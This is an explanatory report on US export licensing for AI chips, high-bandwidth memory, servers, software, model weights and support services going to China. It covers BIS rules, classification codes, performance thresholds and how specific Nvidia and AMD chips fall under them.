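# US export licences for AI technology, goods and services going to China: what needs one and how applications are reviewed

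## How US export licensing works and why it covers AI

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods, software or know-how to a recipient abroad. Most US exports don't need one. But the chips companies use to train and run advanced AI models, the machines that make those chips, and some related software and services do need one when the buyer is in China, or is elsewhere but owned by a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and issues or refuses the licences. Other departments help review applications.

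BIS controls "technology for training or operating AI" through several provisions that it wrote at different times, not through a single legal category. Different provisions determine whether a Chinese company may buy a server, rent time on one in Malaysia or hire an American engineer to keep it running. They all use the same definitions and questions, most of which are older than the AI controls.

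### The statute and the regulations

BIS gets its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. ECRA allows control of "dual-use" items. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), these have both civilian applications and military, terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. BIS exercises its authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the controlled items and set the conditions for exporting them.

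ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so new rules on AI chips can take effect on the day they are published. Two BIS rules did so in 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, covers chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, covers remote access, which means using computing power over a network without possessing the chips.

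### What falls under the regulations

A seller has to determine whether an item is subject to the EAR before asking whether it needs a licence, because not every item subject to the EAR needs one. BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the regulations on scope, covers everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. For most goods going to China that share is 25 percent of the value, but for some chipmaking machines it is zero. Published information and the results of fundamental research meant for publication are not subject to the EAR, which excludes openly published AI papers and most published code.

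The regulations distinguish three kinds of movement:

- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled source code or technical data to a foreign engineer in California also counts, as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residency.
- A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as a server that goes from Singapore to Shenzhen.
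- An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or of use within one foreign country. Nothing has to move: a data centre that keeps its servers and puts them to a new use has made a transfer.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS can control them through foreign direct product rules, which bring foreign-made items under the EAR because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes a chip with machines that are themselves the product of controlled US technology, the chip can be subject to the EAR even if it contains no US parts and never passes through a US port. One such piece of equipment is enough if it is essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

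Each of these rules has a product test (what the item is and how it was made) and a second test based on its destination, user or use. An item that meets both is subject to the EAR, and the seller must then work out separately whether it needs a licence. The rule for advanced AI chips applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

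### The four questions

BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to the steps an exporter should follow, lists five kinds of fact that determine a seller's obligations. Four of them organise nearly everything that follows: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (The fifth is the other party's wider conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, which can rule out a deal whatever the goods.)

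An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is a five-character code that identifies an item on the control list. The first digit gives the field, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item, such as A for finished hardware, B for production equipment, D for software or E for technology, meaning technical know-how. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 3E001 includes the know-how for producing them. Sellers classify their own goods and may ask BIS for a ruling, but a seller who gets the code wrong and ships without a required licence still breaks the law. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99.

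For most listed items, the seller finds the reason for control, such as national security, under the item's ECCN and checks it against the destination in a grid called the Country Chart. A cross in the cell means the shipment needs a licence. The AI chip rules also rely on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* takes that list from the State Department, and it includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

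Whether an export needs a licence can depend on who will receive it. Under the headquarters test, an advanced AI chip needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chip is going. Shipping such a chip to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore requires a licence. BIS introduced the test in October 2023 in a package meant to close loopholes in the previous year's rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Later changes to the regulations left some doubt about whether the test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement had remained in force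 throughout. BIS also keeps lists of particular companies and people to whom a seller may not ship specified items without a licence.

Some uses trigger a licence requirement, such as use in a supercomputer in China. Controls on users and uses can also cover EAR99 items, which are not on the control list, so an ordinary cable or power supply may need a licence if it goes to certain buyers. Whether a licence is needed often depends on the seller's "knowledge", the regulations' term for what the seller knew about the customer and the purpose.

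### Exceptions and review policies

A seller who answers yes to any of these questions does not always have to apply for a licence. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR to make a defined kind of shipment without applying, provided the seller meets its conditions. Exceptions mostly lift requirements that come from the control list and the Country Chart, and seldom lift those that arise from the buyer or the use.

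If no exception fits, the seller applies for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on which review policy the EAR assign to the case. The AI rules mostly use two. Under a *presumption of denial*, the government refuses the application unless the applicant overcomes the presumption. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under *case-by-case review*, officials start with no presumption either way but may still refuse.

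When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated that it would receive about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore discourages some applications, so a count of refusals will understate its effect.

The same chip can face either case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, depending on where it ships from and where it goes. The January 2026 rule covers chips below set limits on memory bandwidth and on total processing performance (TPP, the EAR's measure of computing power). If a seller exports such a chip from the United States to a user in China and supplies the required certifications, officials review the application case by case. If the same chip is reexported to China from a third country, or goes to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, the presumption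 of denial still applies.

### Four layers of control over AI

The controls relevant to AI fall into four layers: items, services and remote access, listed buyers, and chipmaking equipment. BIS started with hardware because advanced chips come from very few companies, while training data and skilled people are hard to stop at a border. US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 percent, according to figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a policy institute's overview of how the controls have spread.

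*Items* are the most developed layer. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that manufacturers package with them, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Related software and know-how have separate codes. AI models themselves have had no code since November 2026, when BIS removed ECCN 4E091. BIS had created that code in January 2025 for the weights of certain models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The code came with the AI Diffusion Rule, which Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes as a scheme that would have sorted the world's countries into three tiers for licensing.

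The Commerce Department can still restrict models that lack a code, because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign persons anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had lifted the restriction by 30 June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the episode did not settle whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

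The newest controls cover *services and remote access*. A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, written before the November 2026 rule, still listed "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain open to China. The new rule restricts large-scale rental by Chinese-headquartered companies from data centres anywhere by requiring licences for the chips. A seller needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre that it knows will provide such access. An operator whose data centre starts to provide it later also needs one, because the use of the chips has changed. The control therefore stays within ECRA's categories of exports, reexports and transfers of items.

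*Listed buyers* are mainly those on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom sellers may not send specified items without a licence. A sale to a listed buyer can need a licence even if the chip thresholds don't require one.

Controls on *chipmaking equipment* are meant to keep China from making substitutes for restricted chips. Chinese factories would need foreign machines to make them, and if they succeeded, controls on finished chips would be much less effective. The United States, Europe and Japan together create 89 percent of the value added in the equipment market, according to the American Action Forum. The United States therefore depends on allied governments for equipment controls, above all the Dutch and the Japanese, in a way that it does not for chip controls.

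### The stated purpose

BIS gave its fullest recent statement of purpose in the November 2026 rule, which calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (SI), following an executive order. BIS is concerned that large amounts of computing power can train and run models capable of supporting "military- and intelligence-related activities". Such models could help a country build better weapons, both conventional ones and weapons of mass destruction. BIS also mentions spying and sabotage through computer networks, the theft of algorithms, and the use of disinformation as a weapon.

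The headquarters test follows from a concern about what a capable model could be used for, so a Chinese company needs a licence even if it has no military customers. The main concession to ordinary business in the November 2026 rule is an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. BIS does not regard these systems as the same kind of threat.

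Licensing policy also has aims other than denial. In January 2026 BIS justified loosening its policy on H200-class chips by citing the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Its November press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. It is hard to use the same licence both to sell more chips abroad and to keep computing power from Chinese developers, and the balance between these aims has shifted with the officials in charge. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, rather than BIS.

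### Timeline

- **October 2022:** BIS imposed China-wide licence requirements on advanced chips, with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking.
- **October 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the chip rules; the headquarters test took effect on 17 November.
- **December 2024:** BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended control over foreign-made equipment, alongside new Entity List entries.
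- **January 2025:** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule, set out worldwide licensing for chips and certain model weights.
- **January 2025:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories new duties to check their customers.
- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
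- **January 2026:** BIS moved certain exports of H200-class chips to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricted remote access, added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

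## Chips, memory and servers that need a licence

Training or running a large AI model takes processors to do the arithmetic, memory to hold the model's numbers close by, and servers that join many processors together. ECCN 3A090 covers processors in paragraphs .a and .b and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own in paragraph .c, while 4A090 covers computers. Entries ending in ".z" cover the same hardware when another feature, such as encryption, gives it a different code. All of these controls except the one on memory depend on how powerful the processor is.

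### Total processing performance

Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are good at this because they apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Since 2017 Nvidia has also built Tensor Cores into GPUs. These are circuits that do little besides multiply such grids. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a calculation that takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

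When training a model, processors repeatedly run examples through it, measure the errors and adjust its weights. When running a finished model (inference), they only pass input through it, once for each word or word fragment (a "token") that the model produces.

TPP measures how fast a chip can do these multiply-and-add steps:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip rated at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does a chip rated at 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

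Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, so TPP is usually the same whichever format the manufacturer advertises. If TPP differs between formats, the highest figure counts. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's B300 does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. Its TPP is therefore 50% higher at 4 bits. Exporters must leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

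BIS set out the thresholds in full in February 2025:

- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

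The licence requirement is the same whether the manufacturer calls the chip a GPU, a tensor processing unit or a neural processor. The November 2026 rule changed which destinations need a licence for these chips, but exports to China needed one both before and after. Morrison Foerster list no change to the thresholds among the rule's amendments.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it in October 2023 because the first version of the control had been easy to design around. That version, from October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and went to Chinese customers without a licence. In 2023 BIS replaced the old criteria with the simpler .a and .b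 paragraphs.

If the rules had dropped the connection test and kept only a TPP limit, a manufacturer could still have avoided them by dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each under the limit, for the customer to wire together. The density test prevents most of this, because a smaller piece of the same silicon has the same density. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of roughly 19. A quarter of it would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19 and it would still fall under 3A090.a. The manufacturer would have to divide the H200 into ten chips to get each one below 1,600, the TPP below which the density test does not apply.

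When BIS calculates performance density, it counts only the area of silicon made with non-planar transistors, the type used in advanced chips since the 2010s. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

The H20 shows how closely a designer can work to these numbers. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Nvidia made it by cutting down the silicon of the H100, its leading chip of 2022. Disabled circuits no longer add to TPP, but they still count as area, so density falls as well. The H20's TPP is 2,368, and over 814 square millimetres that gives a density of about 2.9. Below a TPP of 2,400 the relevant density limit is 3.2, and the H20 passes. At 2,400 the limit drops to 1.6, and a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to stay under it. That is far more than chipmakers can print as a single die. In practice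 2,400 was the ceiling for a single-die data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence, and the H20 came within 2 percent of it. (The government later required a licence for the H20 anyway, outside these thresholds.)

### Chips for data centres and chips for everyone else

Fast gaming cards do the same arithmetic as AI chips. To avoid controlling the whole consumer market, BIS asks whether the manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centres. If it did neither and the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, 3A090.a and .b do not cover the chip, whatever its performance density.

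A consumer chip at 4,800 or above falls under 3A090.a, but a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing may allow the seller to ship it to China after notifying BIS. The exception is also open to data-centre chips in the weaker 3A090.b class, but not to those in 3A090.a, which includes all the leading AI processors.

Whether a chip counts as a data-centre or consumer product depends partly on how the seller markets it. Nvidia has used its AD102 chip in gaming cards and, in a cut-down form, in the L20, a data-centre card for China. Buyers can also put gaming cards in servers, although consumer cards generally have less memory and slower links. The total processing performance (TPP) ceiling of 4,800 limits the computing power of each card exported this way, but not the number of cards one buyer can acquire.

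### Four chips against the thresholds

A chip qualifies for the case-by-case review introduced by the January 2026 rule only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). DRAM is ordinary working memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it. A chip below both limits can still fall under 3A090.a and need a licence.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position |
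|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 3A090 thresholds |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | In 3A090.a; under both January 2026 lines |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 6,000 | In 3A090.a; under both January 2026 lines |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | In 3A090.a; over both January 2026 lines |

The H200 and MI325X figures come from Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The H20's TPP comes from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, which credits the brokerage Bernstein, and the B200's bandwidth comes from AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance*. The ratios in gentic.news' *GPU & Accelerator Comparator* give a B200 speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that making 100,000 H200s for China could displace about 75,000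 B200s with 1.7 times the H200s' combined processing performance. That implies a TPP of about 36,000 for each B200, which is consistent with the speed above.

The MI325X is about 1 percent below the TPP limit, and the H200 is about 25 percent below it. BIS named both in the rule as examples of chips it meant to admit, so it evidently set the limit just above the MI325X. The B200 is well over the limits for both TPP and memory bandwidth. If Nvidia disabled enough of its circuits to meet the TPP limit, the chip would still exceed the bandwidth limit unless Nvidia also removed or slowed some of its memory.

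### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can fetch from its memory each second. It matters most when running a model, because the processor has to read essentially all the weights the model uses to produce each token.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip must read the whole model once for each token it generates for a single user. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 69 tokens a second for that user. The arithmetic uses less than 1 percent of the chip's processing capacity. An H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP, but it can read the same model 57 times a second, so it is about 83 percent as fast for a single user.

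Operators narrow this gap by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so processing power matters more as the batch grows. Processing power also matters more when a model first processes a long prompt, because the model can handle many tokens in parallel. The Institute for Progress still treats bandwidth as the usual bottleneck in inference and processing power as the usual one in training.

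TPP does not measure memory capacity or bandwidth. The H100 and H200 use the same logic die and have the same TPP, but the H200 has six memory stacks of a newer type, compared with five in the H100, and about 43 percent more bandwidth. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the 2023 thresholds, has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and more bandwidth (4,000 GB/s against 3,350). The 2023 rule therefore limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run finished ones.

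Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than processing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. That strengthens the case for the separate bandwidth threshold that BIS set in January 2026. BIS counts every connection between the processor and its memory towards total DRAM bandwidth, even if the memory is in a different package. A seller may leave out memory that the chip reaches over its external links only if it has counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

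### High-bandwidth memory on its own

Processors get most of this bandwidth from HBM, which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. BIS added a control on HBM in December 2024 to make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, since China can make only small quantities of advanced HBM. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024), the same rule created eight control-list entries and revised eight more.

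Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, meaning the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area. Each of the six stacks on an H200 supplies about 800 GB/s. A stack that fast would fall outside the control only if it covered more than 400 square millimetres, about half the area of the processor, and real stacks are much smaller. The paragraph applies whether or not the memory meets the industry's HBM standard. Shipments to China or Macau need a licence unless they meet the conditions of a dedicated licence exception.

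Paragraph .c doesn't apply once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a chip whose main function is processing. Whether the package needs a licence then depends only on the processor's TPP and density. So for a time Nvidia could send China 96 gigabytes of HBM inside each H20 without a licence, while a memory maker needed one to sell the stacks separately. A company could have bought weak processors just to salvage the memory, though removing stacks from a package is difficult and can damage them.

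### Servers and the ".z" entries

AI developers usually buy boards and servers, typically with eight GPUs each, or whole racks with dozens, rather than bare chips. The server supplies power and cooling, an ordinary processor to feed data to the GPUs, and fast links between them, such as Nvidia's NVLink. A large model won't fit in one GPU's memory, so operators spread its weights over several GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. In training, thousands of servers also have to combine their corrections to the weights.

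ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits in 3A090.a or .b. A server whose chips all fall below those limits is outside 4A090, however powerful the whole machine is. The memory threshold in 3A090.c is not used to classify servers.

The control list has many other entries that could fit an AI server. If the machine encrypts data, for example, it may belong under 5A002 or 5A992, the codes for information security. The 2022 rule dealt with this by referring in general terms to any other listed item that met the limits of 3A090 or 4A090, which left exporters to work out what those items were. In 2023 BIS replaced that phrase with .z paragraphs in nine named entries:

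- 3A001.z, for other controlled electronics
- 4A003.z, 4A004.z and 4A005.z, for other controlled computers
- 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z, for information-security hardware
- 5D002.z and 5D992.z, for information-security software

The .z suffix shows exporters, freight companies and customs officers that a product contains an advanced AI chip, and the AI chip licence requirements apply to that product. A computer doesn't become a .z item if its chip is excluded from 3A090 as a consumer product below 4,800.

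### Chips made in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading chips. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, applies to them. This rule can cover any foreign-made item that meets the limits in 3A090, 4A090 or one of the .z entries. Its scope is worldwide, so whether it applies to such an item depends only on how the manufacturer made it. TSMC's advanced factories use American machines and software, so the AI chips they make are subject to the EAR. TSMC may need no licence to deliver an H200 to a Taiwanese server maker with no Chinese parent, but the server maker needs one to ship the finished server to Shanghai.

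The rule applies regardless of the designer's nationality. If a Shanghai company designs an AI chip with its own engineers and orders it from TSMC, TSMC still needs a US licence to send the chips to China. For such orders, TSMC must presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a, and the November 2026 rule made that presumption harder to overcome. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

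Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States. A seller who wants it for an H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to bring the chip to the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests a sample of each batch.

### What the measure misses

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, and chips in use fall short of that peak by very different amounts. The MI325X exceeds the H200 on both measures BIS uses, with 31 percent more TPP and 25 percent more memory bandwidth. But the H200 performed better in SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H200 vs MI325X*, a benchmark that uses an open model from Meta. When both chips served each user at 34 tokens per second, the H200 produced 3,521 tokens per second per chip and the MI325X produced 1,769. At 58 tokens per second per user, the H200 led by 86 percent. The most likely reason is Nvidia's software, which the company has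 spent many years tuning and which neither threshold takes into account.

Software also complicates comparisons with Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, about three-quarters of the H200's and five times the H20's. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. The H20 has 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C and runs Nvidia's software, so an official who compared only TPP would underestimate its value to China.

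Since 2023 there has been no separate threshold for connections between chips. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to report interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit it. The lack of a limit matters most for jobs that spread one model over many chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI325X* notes that in tests with coding agents, data transfer between machines, request routing and the capacity for stored context all affect results alongside raw chip speed. However, BIS had already tried a connection limit, and a manufacturer easily got under it with the A800 and H800.

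The most serious objection to per-chip figures is that a developer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Matching one B200 takes a little over two H200s or about fifteen H20s in total processing performance (TPP), but only two H20s in memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress, in its study of exports of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200), argues that per-chip figures have "limited strategic relevance" when buyers can network the chips in similar ways, and that performance per dollar matters more. It estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more. For the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that the US government declined to clear for export, it estimated the extra cost at about 20 percent.

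These estimates can also support a per-chip limit if its purpose is to make training a given model more expensive, not impossible. Fifteen H20s need far more servers, electricity and cabling than one B200, and larger clusters are harder to keep running. A TPP limit of 2,400 therefore makes training much more expensive, while a limit of 21,000 adds a modest cost that a government could subsidise. BIS has also begun to regulate chips in aggregate. The January 2026 rule caps a product's exports to China in proportion to its US sales, and the November rule counts the combined TPP of a data centre.

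TPP is more practical than better measures of performance because an exporter can calculate it from a data sheet before the sale and a laboratory can check it. BIS tells exporters to assume the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, which discourages understatement. A threshold based on benchmark results would depend on the AI model used in the test, and a software update could raise a chip's score above the threshold after the chip had reached China. That would be a serious defect in a rule that carries criminal penalties.

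Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of the best chips doubles in less than a year and a half, so a fixed threshold leaves Chinese buyers further behind each year until BIS changes it. They calculate that the policy change on H200-class chips could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The H200 still needs a licence, so the gap will shrink only for buyers whose suppliers obtain one.

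## Software, technical data, model weights and support services

The control list has entries for software and "technology" (the EAR's term for know-how) that match its entries for AI chips. Otherwise, a company could undermine the chip controls by sending a Chinese factory the design files for a chip that it could not ship.

### Software and know-how for AI chips

ECCN 3D001 includes software for developing or producing the chips and memory in 3A090, and 3E001 includes the technology for doing so. 4D090 and 4E001 include the equivalent software and technology for the computers in 4A090. *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists these codes alongside the hardware. Sending the production files for an H200 to Shanghai therefore needs a licence, just as sending the H200 does. The November 2026 control on data centres also covers software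 and technology associated with the chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

These entries don't cover most of the software that customers run on the chips, such as training scripts and chatbots, because it isn't for developing or producing processors. Unpublished software of this kind is usually EAR99 or falls under one of the lighter encryption entries, and its owner can normally send it to an ordinary commercial customer in China without a licence. Once the owner publishes it, it is no longer subject to the EAR. If a company releases an open-source training library but keeps a faster version private, the private version is still subject to the EAR.

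The exclusion for fundamental research similarly covers a university group that designs an AI accelerator and is free to publish its results. If a sponsor can hold the results back, the group loses the exclusion and 3E001 may apply.

One provision in section 742.6 controls technology exported from China. A Chinese company that designs an AI chip with American design software needs a US licence to send the production technology to a factory abroad, unless the factory is in one of two groups of mostly allied and partner countries. BIS claims authority over this technology because it is the direct product of US software, even if Chinese engineers did all the work in China.

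### Releases inside the United States

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the deemed-export rule applies to releases of technology or source code to foreign persons inside the United States, but not to releases of object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. A release can be a conversation, an email or a look at a screen, under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*. Using a password or key to give someone access to controlled source code needs the same authorisation as sending them the code. Permanent residents and "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can see the material without a licence.

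Section 742.6, as it stood in June 2026, exempts deemed exports from the licence requirements for advanced chips, HBM and the related software and technology. A Chinese citizen on a work visa can therefore help design a controlled processor in California without a licence under those provisions. If a colleague emails the design files to that person in Shanghai, the email is an actual export and needs a licence.

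The exemption is narrower for the most advanced manufacturing. ECCN 3E905 covers know-how for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the design the newest factories use. Releasing it to a Chinese citizen in the United States requires authorisation, and a separate BIS general licence covers some existing employees.

### ECCN 4E091 and its removal

None of these entries covers a trained model. The short-lived ECCN 4E091, created by the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of "closed-weight" models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Ten thousand H200s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 290 days to perform that many operations.

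Exporting such weights anywhere would have required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a licence exception that companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could have used for most destinations, but not for countries under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, so the presumption of denial would have applied to exports there.

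Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing power was used to train them. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, even above the threshold, because refusing a Chinese company a closed model achieves little if it can download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone released a stronger open one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg mention no condition that the open model's developer be American, so a good enough Chinese release could have freed American closed models from the licence requirement.

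Two further provisions addressed ways to avoid the code. A new foreign direct product rule would have covered weights that a developer produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. BIS also added a warning sign, "red flag 28", to its guidance for exporters. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it concerned cloud companies in the United States that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The subsidiary could then pass the model to its parent, even though no chips had left the country.

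BIS never enforced any of this. It abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month companies would have had to start complying with most of it. However, section 742.6 still contained a worldwide licence requirement for 4E091 weights in June 2026, and the code remained until the November 2026 rule removed it.

### What still restricts model weights

Unpublished model weights that are in the United States or of US origin remain subject to the EAR. They have no classification code of their own, so they are EAR99 unless another entry describes them. A developer can therefore send them to an ordinary company in China without a licence, regardless of how much computing power was used in training, but needs one if the recipient is on certain lists or if the developer knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with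 Anthropic in June 2026.

The January 2026 rule also restricts weights trained in China on H200-class chips that the buyer rents out as a cloud service. As part of the certifications the rule requires, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer those weights to an end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. The buyer and its customers must also not give prohibited parties, such as military-intelligence users, remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

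Read literally, the condition would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone might download it. BIS did not discuss that case when it issued the rule. The clause on weights also does not cover a Chinese laboratory that buys the chips for its own use and rents none out, though the exporter must still confirm that the chips are not for a military or weapons use.

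The duty comes from the licence for the chips, not from any classification of the weights, so it is much narrower than the 2025 foreign direct product rule, which would have applied to advanced closed weights however the developer had obtained the chips. A Chinese company that trains a model on smuggled processors is not bound by the duty because it has given no certification, although the smuggling is illegal.

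### Support by US persons

The EAR mostly regulate items, so someone who sells only services usually doesn't need a licence. The main exception is Section 744.6, which applies to "US persons": citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States.

A US person needs a licence to "support" certain activities even if no item subject to the EAR is involved. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* lists work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, with country limits that vary by activity. It also lists any "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in China and several other countries. Support includes moving foreign goods between foreign countries for these purposes and, more important for AI, performing "any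 contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" these activities or end users.

The rule covers support that "may assist or benefit" a prohibited activity, so the help need not be decisive. It applies only if the person providing the support knows about the connection to that activity. BIS reviews applications for military-intelligence support under a presumption of denial. It refuses applications for weapons work if the support would make a material contribution.

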